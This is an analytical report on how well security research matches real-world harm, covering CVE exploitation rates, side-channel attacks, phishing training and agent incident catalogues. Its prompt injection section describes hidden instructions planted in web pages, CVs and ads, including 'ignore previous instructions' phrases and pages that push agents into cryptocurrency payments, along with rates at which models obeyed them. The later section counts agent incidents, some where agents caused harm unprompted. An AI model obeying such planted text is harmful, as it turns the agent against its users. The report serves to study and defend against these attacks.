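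The highest of these figures, 39,925, is probably an overestimate. Mell and Spring treat LEV as a lower bound, because attackers are more likely to reuse a flaw than its EPSS score implies. However, repeat attacks can also make LEV too high. Suppose twenty flaws each score 0.05 every month, and attackers exploit only one of them, the same one each month. The scores are right on average, since attackers use one flaw in twenty each month. But after 20 months LEV gives each flaw a probability of 64%, which implies about 13 exploited flaws when there is only one. Real attackers are less consistent. Still, Empirical Security's total of 19,000 known exploited CVEs, from more than a year later, is less than half of 39,925.

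The error is smaller for recent flaws because there are fewer scores to combine, and 1.5% is close to VulnCheck's 1.4%. So before AI-assisted discovery took off, about 1.5% was a reasonable estimate for flaws up to two years old.

### Patching by severity or by prediction

Empirical Security judges a patching rule by three measures. Effort is the share of all CVEs that the rule selects, coverage is the share of exploited CVEs that it selects, and efficiency is the share of its selected CVEs that attackers exploit.

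The table applies the published percentages to 100,000 flaws, roughly the number published in 2026 by mid-November, and compares three rules for choosing which to patch. The first is to patch every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The second is to patch the flaws with the highest EPSS scores, using a cut-off that covers about the same share of exploited flaws as the first rule. The third is a stricter severity rule.

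| Rule | Period of data | Flaws to patch | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | March 2025 | 50,700 | about 3,000 | 75% |
| Highest EPSS scores (version 4) | March 2025 | 6,000 | about 2,800 | about 75% |
| CVSS 7 or higher | January to May 2026 | 50,500 | about 2,600 | 77% |
| CVSS 9 or higher | January to May 2026 | 14,400 | about 1,400 | 40% |

In the 2025 data, the severity rule requires about 17 patches for each exploited flaw it covers, and the EPSS rule requires about two. Raising the severity threshold to 9 saves a lot of work but loses almost half the coverage. The EPSS result is from 2025 because Empirical Security's 2026 benchmarks compare severity with the company's own model rather than EPSS. EPSS has improved since then. Version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a test where version 4 scored 0.514. On that test, a random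 guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

The comparison favours EPSS in some ways. Jacobs helped create it, and his company sells support for it. The test also counts exploitation activity, which EPSS is trained to predict, and weights every exploited flaw equally. An organisation that can survive a defaced website but not a stolen customer database has good reason to consider severity too.

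US federal agencies now have to weigh both the likelihood and the consequences of an attack when deciding what to patch first. A June directive (CISA, 2026) ranks patches by four factors: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and what a successful attack would achieve. Agencies no longer have to set priorities by CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. EPSS scores are not among the four factors.

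Researchers who choose flaws to study because of their high severity scores have only weak evidence that attackers use those flaws. Half of all scored CVEs are rated 7 or higher, and only about one in twenty of those shows exploitation activity in a given month.

### CVEs in academic papers

Many researchers report CVEs to show that their work matters in practice. Schloegel and colleagues collected 7,785 papers published from 1999 to 2024 at the four leading security conferences and found that 1,167 (15%) mentioned at least one CVE. The share rose from 10.7% in 2010–2014 to 18.7% in 2020–2024.

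The number of CVEs mentioned per paper varies widely by subject. Papers on fuzzing mentioned an average of 7.6. Papers on attacks against machine learning averaged 0.05, and 66 papers related to differential privacy, a mathematical way of protecting individuals in published statistics, mentioned none. A funder that rewarded CVEs would therefore favour fuzzing over privacy, regardless of which prevents more harm.

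Schloegel and colleagues looked at 304 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose authors claimed to have found a total of 1,803 CVEs. At least two specialists checked public records and bug reports for each CVE to see how the software's maintainers had responded.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers fixed the flaw | 1,135 | 63% |
| Maintainers confirmed it without fixing it | 54 | 3% |
| CVE record still withheld from the public | 274 | 15% |
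| Software apparently no longer supported | 101 | 6% |
| Too little public information | 161 | 9% |
| Maintainers ignored the report | 26 | 1% |
| Maintainers opposed the CVE | 52 | 3% |

The last five outcomes make up the 34% of CVEs that Schloegel and colleagues call unconfirmed or disputed. This figure overstates the problem, because nearly half of these CVEs had records that were still withheld, and most of those came from papers published in 2024, the year they finished their work. Among the CVEs whose records were not withheld, maintainers had fixed or confirmed 78%. Schloegel and colleagues class only 13% of the CVEs as potentially problematic. However, nobody could check a further 981 CVEs, because 57 papers claimed them without giving the identifiers.

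Fuzzing papers supplied 694 of the 1,803 CVEs (38%) and 31 of the 52 that maintainers opposed. Opposition also depended on who assigned the CVE. Authorities that assign CVEs for other people's software, such as MITRE, accounted for 49 of the 52. Companies and projects that assign CVEs only for their own products accounted for 505 CVEs in the sample, and maintainers opposed three of those.

Some of the disputed reports describe no plausible attack. In one, the reporter complained that a function in a JavaScript library for controlling a video tool would run any command passed to it, which is the function's purpose. In another case, researchers claimed 61 CVEs in internet-connected devices, at least 47 of them in products that had reached or were nearing the end of support.

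Old products can still matter to attackers. Mell and Spring cite an estimate that 66% of exploits target vulnerabilities at least five years old. A manufacturer's silence about an abandoned device is weak evidence of whether criminals will attack it. The KEV catalogue may not help either, because CISA lists a flaw only if users can do something about it.

In early 2024 the team also surveyed 103 people, most of them professors, about CVEs. They had invited 200 randomly chosen conference reviewers and asked them to share the survey with their research groups. Of the participants, 54% wrongly believed that someone must verify a vulnerability before it can have a CVE. Among those with experience as reviewers, 68% said that CVEs improved their impression of a paper, but 67% of all participants said CVEs should not affect whether a conference accepts a paper. Participants also rated six ways of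 showing real-world impact. Tests on popular software came first, evidence that attackers could probably exploit the flaws came second, and CVEs came last.

The evidence is mixed on how much CVEs influence reviewers' decisions. At the start of the survey, half the participants read an invented abstract that mentioned "several CVEs", and half read one that mentioned "several vulnerabilities". The two groups' ratings of the paper's impact did not differ significantly. But the public reviews for one leading conference in 2024 cited CVEs as a reason to accept at least five of the 19 accepted papers that claimed them. Some reviewers also ask for CVEs, and about a third of participants said that reviewers had brought them up when a paper contained none.

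Schloegel and colleagues calculate a 99% chance that CVEs will improve at least one of four reviewers' opinions. The estimate relies on self-reports and assumes that the four react independently. The experiment is better evidence about first impressions, and it found no clear effect. The published reviews suggest that CVEs may matter more later, when reviewers have to justify accepting a paper.

### Matching academic CVEs with attacks

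Schloegel and colleagues tracked how maintainers responded to academic CVEs but did not measure exploitation. Maintainers fixed 1,135 of the 1,803 CVEs, which shows that they thought those flaws worth fixing, but not that anyone attacked them. If attackers exploited academic CVEs at Mell and Spring's 1.5% rate, they would have exploited about 27 of the 1,803.

Someone could measure it by matching their kind of data with lists of exploited flaws:

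1. Collect the CVEs that researchers claim as their own findings, leaving out those they only cite.
2. Look up each one in the KEV catalogue and in at least one wider list, and record when exploitation was first reported.
3. Choose several comparison CVEs for each, published in the same month, in similar products and with similar severity scores.
4. Count exploitation within a fixed period, such as two years from publication, so that older CVEs do not get more time.
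5. Separate attacks that began before the research became public from those that began afterwards.

The comparison group is needed because the lists do not cover all software equally. If researchers tend to test small open-source programs that US agencies don't use, few of their CVEs will be in the KEV catalogue even if attackers exploit them.

The number of exploited CVEs would also be small. At the KEV catalogue's rate of about half a percent, only nine of the 1,803 CVEs would be listed, and the actual count could easily be five or fourteen by chance. With the wider lists, the expected 27 might be enough to detect a large difference from other CVEs, but only about ten of them would come from fuzzing papers, and most other topics would have two or three at most. Comparing topics would require more years of papers or access to the sensor data that security companies hold.

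A low exploitation rate could mean that researchers got the flaws fixed before attackers used them, as happened with EchoLeak. A high rate could mean that researchers chose the software that attackers care about, or that attackers learned from the papers. Comparing the dates of the papers and the attacks would help separate these two explanations.

### How AI is changing the rates

In 2026 AI began to change both the number of known flaws and the way attackers exploit them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching caused most of the growth in CVEs. Many researchers and companies are doing this work. VulnCheck credits Anthropic, which runs the flaw-finding programme Glasswing, with 442 CVEs by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total.

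Attackers are exploiting more flaws as well. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reported that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Over the same eight months, disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 a month.

Whether the exploited share has changed depends on which list is used. VulnCheck's figure has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the number of CVEs. KEV additions have grown more slowly, falling relative to new CVEs from about 0.5% in 2025 to 0.3% in 2026. Someone relying only on the KEV figures might conclude that the average new flaw is less dangerous than before.

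As with Verizon's error breaches, a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer cases. Suppose people would have found 50,000 flaws anyway, and AI tools found another 50,000 that no attacker wanted to exploit. The exploitation rate would halve, but the number of exploited flaws would stay the same. Anyone using a rate to set priorities should therefore report that number too.

Attackers also seem to be moving faster. The Google researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to quick attacks on flaws that vendors have already disclosed and patched, and much less to new zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to locate these flaws by comparing a program before and after the patch. In KBY Technologies' count, 71% of the 2026 KEV additions have a 2026 CVE number, and the share dating from 2023 or earlier fell from 22% to 13%. Some of this shift would have happened even if attackers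 were no faster, because there are so many more new CVEs.

Defenders have meanwhile become slower. The median patching time rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and organisations fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Attackers may now have time to exploit flaws that most organisations would once have patched before a working exploit was available.

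Forecasts based on earlier years have already gone wrong. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted 66,000 CVEs for 2026, but the actual number passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). EPSS may have a similar problem because it is trained on past attacks. If AI makes a difficult kind of flaw easy to exploit, EPSS could score such flaws too low until its developers have seen enough attacks to retrain it. Empirical Security tested EPSS version 5 on data from May 2026, before KEV additions sped up. CISA added 172 flaws to KEV from January to July, slightly more than the 152 it added in the same months a year earlier. From August to 27 November it added 152, up from 72 in the same period a year earlier.

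Research groups can reduce the problem by calculating a separate exploitation rate for each month's CVEs. They could count how many of January's CVEs attackers exploited within 90 days, then do the same for February's. This gives each month's CVEs the same amount of time and shows a change within months. A single rate for all CVEs would mostly reflect how attackers behaved before 2026.

AI also makes CVE counts less useful for judging research. In Schloegel and colleagues' sample, which ends in 2024, only 54 of the 304 papers claimed ten or more CVEs. Researchers with AI tools can now find that many flaws with much less effort, so funders should ask for stronger evidence, such as a working attack on widely used software.

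## Judging whether a mismatch is a mistake

A topic can have far more or far fewer papers than its recorded harm seems to justify without anyone having made a mistake. Processor side channels, for example, were the largest single research topic of 2023 but have no category of their own in Verizon's breach figures. Researchers may have been wasting their time, or they may have been studying these attacks before criminals began using them. A funder needs evidence beyond the paper and breach counts to tell which.

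### Five questions

Anyone who finds a large gap between a topic's research share and its harm share can ask:

1. **Did the research come early enough to prevent the harm?** Compare the date of the first demonstration with that of the first recorded attack, and check whether a fix reached users in between.
2. **Is a defence hiding the harm?** If most systems have a working defence, a low harm share partly measures the defence.
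3. **Would the harm go unseen?** The best evidence comes from tests in which someone ran the attack with permission and then asked whether the target's monitoring had noticed.
4. **Would more research reduce the harm, or only better practice?** If a remedy works but few people use it, another remedy may not help much.
5. **Do incentives alone explain the attention?** Researchers may choose a topic because it is easy to publish on. A useful check is whether people with their own money at stake act on the results.

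A surplus of papers is probably a mistake if attacks would be easy to see, nobody has seen any for years, no defence explains their absence, and nobody outside research uses the findings. A shortage is probably a mistake if the harm is clear, the known remedies fail, and few people are working on better ones. Most topics fall between these cases, and the answer may differ for research on attacks, defences and how often attacks happen.

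### Processor side channels

Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker running code on the same processor can work out secrets from those traces by timing how quickly data comes back. CERT/CC's official notice *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (4 January 2018) describes two such attacks, Meltdown and Spectre. Researchers are still finding new ones. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* lists two from November 2026 that let a dishonest cloud host read data inside AMD's protected virtual machines.

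The closest anyone has come to seeing Spectre used in a real attack was in February 2021, when somebody uploaded a working exploit to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. According to *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021), the program could find a chosen file on a Linux machine and copy out its contents. But Binary Defense, a security company, concluded that the samples appeared to come from Canvas, a commercial kit for testing an organisation's own defences.

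Reports of attacks on cloud platforms are just as scarce. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues wrote in *Rain* that nobody had reported a realistic attack of this kind on a real cloud before theirs. In August 2026, Schwarzl and Pedersen reported in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* no signs of active exploitation in three years on Cloudflare's platform, which runs many customers' programs side by side. So as of 2026, researchers have used working exploits against live commercial systems, but no victim is publicly known.

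Hertogh and colleagues rented machines from Google and Amazon as ordinary customers would, with both companies' permission and no other customers on the hardware. They combined two weaknesses that providers had considered harmless individually. One was L1TF, a 2018 flaw that lets a customer's virtual machine read whatever is in the processor core's fastest cache. Providers had dealt with it by clearing the cache and keeping customers who don't trust each other off the same core. The other was in the code of the hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' machines apart. The researchers could trick this code into loading almost any data into the cache, then use L1TF to read it. On Google's cloud, they stole a web server's private encryption key in an average of 15 hours. On Amazon's, they got only non-sensitive data because Amazon had an extra layer of protection. Neither company's monitoring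 detected the attacks.

Cloudflare's detector missed an attack too. The company built it after a 2021 assessment, in response to an attack that leaked 120 bits an hour. The newer attack leaked up to 12 bits a second, up to 360 times faster. The detector isolated a suspicious program only after the program finished running, and the researchers kept theirs running for hours.

When monitoring misses tests like these, a record of no attacks is much weaker evidence that none happened. Suppose a provider's monitoring catches one side-channel attack in ten, and criminals carried out five last year. The chance that the provider caught none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

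Defences may explain part of the lack of reported attacks, because cloud providers have installed many since 2018. But criminals may also have had little interest, since buying a stolen password is an easier way in. VUSec, the research group behind *Rain*, lists reasons why people still doubt the threat after eight years of work: the attacks demand expert knowledge, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only if the attacker shares a processor with the victim.

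The fixes also take money and computing time. Fully stopping L1TF on older processors means switching off a feature that virtual machines rely on for speed, and Hertogh and colleagues say the loss is so great that providers settle for partial measures. If nobody was ever going to attack, much of the money and computing time used for even these partial fixes was wasted.

Google agreed that the attack by Hertogh and colleagues directly threatened its customers, and paid them more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. Google and Amazon also installed the researchers' patch. Incentives probably attract people to this topic, since new processor flaws still get media attention, but they don't explain Google's response. The surplus of papers on side channels is therefore hard to call a mistake as a whole. The best case is for work that removes root causes or helps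 providers notice attacks, because partial fixes can fail in combination and monitoring has missed researchers' test attacks. Work on another attack variant that needs the same access and has the same fix is harder to justify.

### Prompt injection

The record for prompt injection has changed much faster. Researchers had shown by early 2023 that text planted on a web page could redirect an AI system that read it, and in January 2025 EchoLeak brought the technique to a widely used office product. The first uses outside research were mostly petty. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their CVs and academics who hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers. The academics' hidden requests became news in July 2025.

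In the most thorough count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of these instructions. When the researchers added results from two other search services, the most common template told AI systems to return random numbers. Many others were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots. The search missed instructions that used none of the listed phrases, so it probably undercounts careful attackers.

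More serious attempts followed within months. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI ad checker to approve it, but knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google's researchers found that malicious injections on the public web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that most examples were still crude. In July 2026 *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

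The first reported attempts to defraud people this way therefore came almost three years after the early demonstrations. That was enough time to develop defences, which is a good argument for having started early.

A planted instruction does harm only if an AI system follows it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. The highest rate of following them was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page's structure, such as which words were headings and which were hidden comments.

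These figures give a rough estimate of how often an agent might be misled. Suppose a service's agents read ten million pages a day, chosen at random from the web. They would encounter about 80 pages with planted instructions. At the 8% rate, they would obey the instructions on about six of those pages, and at 1%, on fewer than one. Most of those instructions would be harmless. But agents don't visit pages at random, and a criminal can put an instruction where a particular company's agents are sure to read it. The estimate describes the background level in late 2025 and can't be used to judge the risk of a targeted attack like EchoLeak.

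The harm could also be hard to see. About 70% of the planted instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and an agent that follows one may produce only a slightly wrong answer. A company might never connect a bad hiring recommendation with a sentence hidden in a CV.

Developers can fix part of this problem with ordinary practice, by keeping a web page's structure when an agent reads it instead of reducing the page to plain text. In these trials, that eliminated most of the cases in which the agent obeyed instructions in the page. But the underlying weakness still needs research, because language models have no reliable way to separate their instructions from the material they are reading.

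Each new demonstration of the same flaw adds less information. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same flaw. A funder could reasonably refuse a fifth demonstration and still pay for work on separating instructions from data, or on measuring how often agents obey planted text in normal use.

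### Phishing

Phishing has the opposite problem. It started 16% of the breaches in Verizon's latest figures, while its share of research may be shrinking. Phishing is already causing harm, so the important question is whether more research would help.

Many organisations rely on training in which they send employees fake phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks on the link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation, over eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. After clicking, four groups saw different kinds of training page, and the control group saw only an error message.

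Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. One reason is that the training reached few people, since a median of 10% of employees clicked in a given exercise. Those who did click rarely read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them.

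More encouragingly, employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email. But people who finish an optional exercise may be more careful to begin with, so Ho and colleagues leave open whether the training caused the difference.

Several earlier studies had found that training worked, but some of them had only tracked failure rates over time, without a comparison group. This is unreliable because failure rates depend on which email is sent. Some of Ho and colleagues' fake emails fooled 1–2% of recipients, and others fooled more than 30%. An organisation that sent a persuasive email in January and a clumsy one in June would see a large improvement even if its employees had learned nothing. An earlier randomised study of 14,000 corporate employees over 15 months had found no benefit from training and some evidence of harm, though it also found that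 employees' reports of suspicious emails could help an organisation detect phishing quickly.

Phishing-resistant login removes the need to spot a fake site. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the user's device proves its identity through a cryptographic exchange tied to the real site's address. A fake site has a different address, so it gets nothing it can use on the real one. Employees may click just as often as before, but the attacker doesn't get a password. The method doesn't stop malware attachments or callers who talk someone into making a payment, and it protects only accounts that no longer accept a password as a fallback.

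For stolen logins, then, the main gap is in putting known defences into practice. Organisations can adopt phishing-resistant login without more research on how to recognise suspicious emails. Research could still help with obstacles to adoption, such as account recovery and old software, and with deception that a login method can't stop.

Trials like this one can also end useless spending. Ho and colleagues describe phishing training as a multi-billion-dollar industry. According to a University of Chicago summary, insurers and regulators often require such practices despite little public scientific evidence for them. A few more large trials might do more good than many more phishing papers, so research share is a poor measure of what the field lacks.

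### What makes a topic easy to publish

Trials like these are rare partly because they are hard to arrange. Ho and colleagues needed a cooperative employer, months of exercises and a control group, and their main result was that a popular product barely works. Researchers find other topics more attractive for several reasons.

The most obvious incentive is to work on something new. Demir and colleagues found that papers on popular or emerging topics tend to attract more citations, which help researchers get jobs and grants. Testing an old defence in an ordinary company is unlikely to make the topic popular.

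The availability of data matters too. A researcher can download a public dataset in an afternoon, but getting records from a working network may take months of negotiation. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, write that researchers have long regarded scarce data as a major obstacle to studying intrusion detection, the automatic search for attacks in network traffic. Many new datasets have appeared, but a dataset that is easy to get isn't necessarily good. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a position paper, reviewed a few from the sharing site Kaggle and found severe problems, including uncertainty about where the data came from. It calls intrusion detection research almost entirely incomparable and irreproducible, which is a sweeping judgement for a paper that reviewed so few datasets.

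Reviewers can also quickly judge a numerical result, such as the number of CVEs in some fields or detection accuracy in others. *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) says many papers mainly try to outperform earlier methods, often with little attention to practical matters such as the hardware a company would need.

Finally, some threat models suit publication better than others. A researcher can assume an attacker has exactly the access that makes an experiment clean, without checking whether real attackers have it. It is harder to write an elegant paper about ordinary mistakes, such as an administrator forgetting to close an old account.

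Malware research shows the combined effect. Botacin (2023) reported in *Why Is Our Security Research Failing?* that more than half of the published papers proposed an engineering solution, while only a few built on earlier measurements of the problem. More than 99% of computers had multicore processors, but fewer than 1% of the studies included malware that used more than one core.

Intrusion detection is the best-documented case of research cut off from practice. *SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers have over several decades published hundreds of papers on improving, strengthening or evading these systems. It concludes that real operations hardly reflect their findings. Some of the papers evaluate a system without testing it on a network, even an artificial one. Others overlook that a detection system can't be expected to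 work well once an attacker controls it.

The review also points out that security staff investigate high-level reports, while researchers often grade a classifier on individual pieces of traffic. As an invented example, suppose a network carries a million connections a day, 100 of them malicious, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of both the malicious and the harmless ones. It catches 99 attacks a day but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. A paper could report 99% accuracy for this system, but staff would soon switch it off because almost all of its alerts are false.

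The review is mainly a reflective argument supported by one case study, so it doesn't measure how many papers have each fault. But research on related problems is consistent with it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) covered 119 publications and other records on sorting security alerts, and concluded that algorithms had advanced faster than their testing in operation. Academics had also paid little attention to how practitioners do the job. *How It's Made* (2026), which appeared only in September 2026, claims to give the first academic description of how people write network detection rules.

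Incentives explain much of the attention to intrusion detection, since the people who defend networks mostly don't use the results. This is a reason to change the research but not necessarily to do less of it, because attackers do break into networks and someone has to detect them. It is much harder to test whether funding drives the choice of topic across the field. Demir and colleagues left funding out of their analysis because departments rarely disclose budgets and grant proposals aren't public.

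### Looking further ahead than incident response

Many academics would defend the mismatch between research topics and reported incidents. Incident responders already deal with last year's attacks, and companies have good reason to pay for protection against them. Universities can work on dangers that nobody will pay to study yet. If their papers covered the same problems as breach reports, universities would be repeating industry's work after a delay.

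Side channels are some of the best evidence for this reply. Cloud providers still run large numbers of older processors, which is why a flaw from January 2018 could expose a private key in 2025. Incident responders can't redesign a chip that is already in a data centre, so someone has to find such flaws before the chip is made, or at least early enough to influence the next generation. At that stage there are no incidents to count.

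Botacin warns researchers against looking too much at industry as well as too little. For example, many studies use antivirus companies' malware labels, but the companies label the same files differently, so comparisons between studies may be unfair.

The reply is weaker when researchers use it to excuse any topic. A claim to be early is a forecast, so a research group can write down what would have to change before attackers used the technique, and roughly when. For prompt injection, the forecast in 2023 might have been that attacks would follow once AI systems could read private mail or spend money, and that has largely happened. Intrusion detection researchers can't claim to be early, because their subject is decades old and the networks and attackers already exist. Side-channel researchers are somewhere in between. Eight years without a known victim doesn't refute their claim, because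 these attacks are so hard to detect, but they should be able to say what would make the attacks worth a criminal's time.

### When nothing happens after a fix

Suppose a company installs a defence that came out of academic research, then records no attacks for three years. The defence may have stopped attacks, there may have been none to stop, or attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing. The record would be empty in all three cases, so nobody can use it to prove that the research was needed or that it was wasted.

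When defended systems have no recorded attacks, comparing them with similar undefended systems can help show why. Both groups should be observed over the same period, with monitoring equally likely to detect an attack. If only the undefended systems have recorded attacks, the defence is probably working. If neither group has any, either attackers aren't interested or the monitoring can't detect their attacks. A few authorised test attacks will show whether the monitoring works.

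Randomisation makes the comparison much stronger. In slides for the Black Hat security conference, the phishing team argued for testing security measures the way doctors test treatments. It would be wrong to leave customers exposed to a serious known flaw for an experiment, but large organisations rarely install anything everywhere at once. A company that needs a year to move its offices to phishing-resistant login could choose the order at random, then compare how often accounts are stolen in offices that have switched and in offices that are still waiting. For attacks on servers, researchers can set up decoy machines with and without the defence, which puts no customers at risk.

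Removing a defence sometimes creates a natural comparison. In 2025 Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, turned off some of its protections against Spectre and Meltdown. Readers debated the decision under Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025). Analysts could in principle compare machines running without these protections with similar ones that kept them, but they would first need a reliable way to detect side-channel attacks.

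A small comparison with no attacks in either group can't rule out a serious problem, because detecting rare attacks requires watching many systems. If analysts watch n undefended systems for a year and see no attacks, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 systems, that is 0.3%. If the monitoring catches only one attack in ten, the upper limit rises to about 3%, or up to 30 attacks a year on those 1,000 systems.

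Attackers' reactions can bias the result in either direction. Attackers who find one office protected may attack an unprotected one instead, which makes the defence look better than it is. If nearly everyone has the defence, attackers may not develop the attack at all. The few undefended systems then stay safe as well, and the defence looks useless. Comparing whole regions or industries that adopted the defence at different times would reduce both problems, although such groups differ in other ways.

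Even a perfect trial of a defence wouldn't show how valuable the research behind it was, because engineers might have built the same defence without the papers. To judge that, an analyst has to trace who knew what and when, which is unusually easy for the *Rain* attack. Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit this route in practice. The researchers informed Google and Amazon in May 2025, and both companies then installed a patch the researchers had written. It is hard to see who else would have fixed the problem that year, but we still don't know whether a criminal would ever have used the attack.

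## Reading the public record of agent incidents

Agent safety has no equivalent of Verizon's breach report. Anyone who wants to calculate harm shares for agents has to use either public catalogues, which draw mainly on news stories and researchers' write-ups, or accounts that laboratories and testing institutes publish about their own agents' behaviour. The catalogues contain few harmless accidents, while the laboratories' accounts consist mostly of them, so the choice of source can decide the result.

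### What the catalogues count

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from every kind of AI system and groups the reports about each event under one incident number. Of five incidents it featured in September 2026, two involved police officers who used a licence-plate reading system to track women they knew. In the others, a medical transcription tool added false drug use to a patient's record, a man allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour, and an attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing. None is a clear case of an agent causing harm through its tools, so the database's total may rise for reasons unrelated to agents.

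Entries can also appear years after the events they describe. A local television station had reported one of the police cases in October 2022, and the stabbing took place in October 2024. Treating September's entries as September's events would misdate the first by almost four years and the second by almost two.

The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event and generates labels for the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the place, according to Kumar and colleagues. The monitor includes hazards as well as incidents. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so a flaw like EchoLeak can qualify even if it harmed no one. An agent failure that no journalist covers can't appear. A third resource, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, relabels incidents from the AI Incident Database, so adding their totals would count the same incidents twice.

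The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), compiled by Kumar and colleagues, is narrower. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, court records, academic papers and the press, and found 602 candidates. Many were duplicates, because one flaw may have an advisory, a blog post and a news story. Merging 115 of them left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needed a web page that the researchers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation stating that the event happened, which proves that a source made the claim but not that it is true. They set aside 52 leads that lacked this support.

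An agent acted in only 380 of the 487 records. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in two a tester only drew out a response. The records also differ widely in scale. A malware campaign with thousands of victims and a single deleted database each get one record. AIR has too little information on financial losses for anyone to weight the records by cost, as Verizon could with insurance claims.

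One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all of them. The second reviewer could see the first one's decisions, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent acted. Of the records where they judged that it did, 33% involve realised harm. That share would be as low as 27% or as high as 42% if every debatable case were decided the same way.

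### Why AIR's 38% is not a measure of risk

In the whole catalogue, 184 of 487 records involve realised harm, or 38%. It would be easy to read this as the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. But the figure depends mainly on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Share of all records | Realised harm | Share with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 23% | 92 | 84% |
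| No-adversary failure | 92 | 19% | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 41% | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 18% | 3 | 3% |

In responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor before publishing it, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. Research demonstrations and reports of this kind rarely involve a victim. One exception is a demonstration in which code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

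The 38% is an average of the last column, weighted by the number of records in each row, so it can change with how many flaws researchers report or demonstrate, even if agents are equally dangerous. If researchers had privately reported twice as many flaws, with the same proportion causing harm, AIR would have 686 records and 186 realised harms, and the overall share would drop to 27%. If researchers had reported and demonstrated nothing, the share would be 179 of 202, or 89%.

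AIR also has no exposure data, and companies seldom report when a safeguard has worked. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their counts to estimate how often agents fail or to rank vendors.

Only five of AIR's 92 no-adversary failures were harmless, probably because few near misses become public. If an agent tries to delete a database but lacks permission, its owner has little reason to tell anyone, and a journalist has little to write about. The 95% harm rate for these failures therefore does not mean that an agent's unprompted mistakes nearly always hurt someone.

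### How much of the harm had no adversary

A group choosing whether to research attacks or accidents needs to know how much of the recorded harm each has caused. In AIR's data, the answer depends on whether the count includes self-driving vehicles and other physical machines that contain no generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. Among all records where the agent acted, no-adversary failures account for 77 of 124 realised harms, or 62%. Without those machines, they account for 34 of 81, or 42%.

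| Realised harm where the agent acted | All agents | Generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| No-adversary failures | 77 (62%) | 34 (42%) |
| Attacks seen in the wild | 44 (35%) | 44 (54%) |
| Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations | 3 (2%) | 3 (4%) |
| Total | 124 | 81 |

All 44 of the excluded records are no-adversary failures, and 43 of them involve realised harm. Leaving them out therefore subtracts 43 from both parts of the fraction:

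(77 − 43) / (124 − 43) = 34 / 81 = 42%

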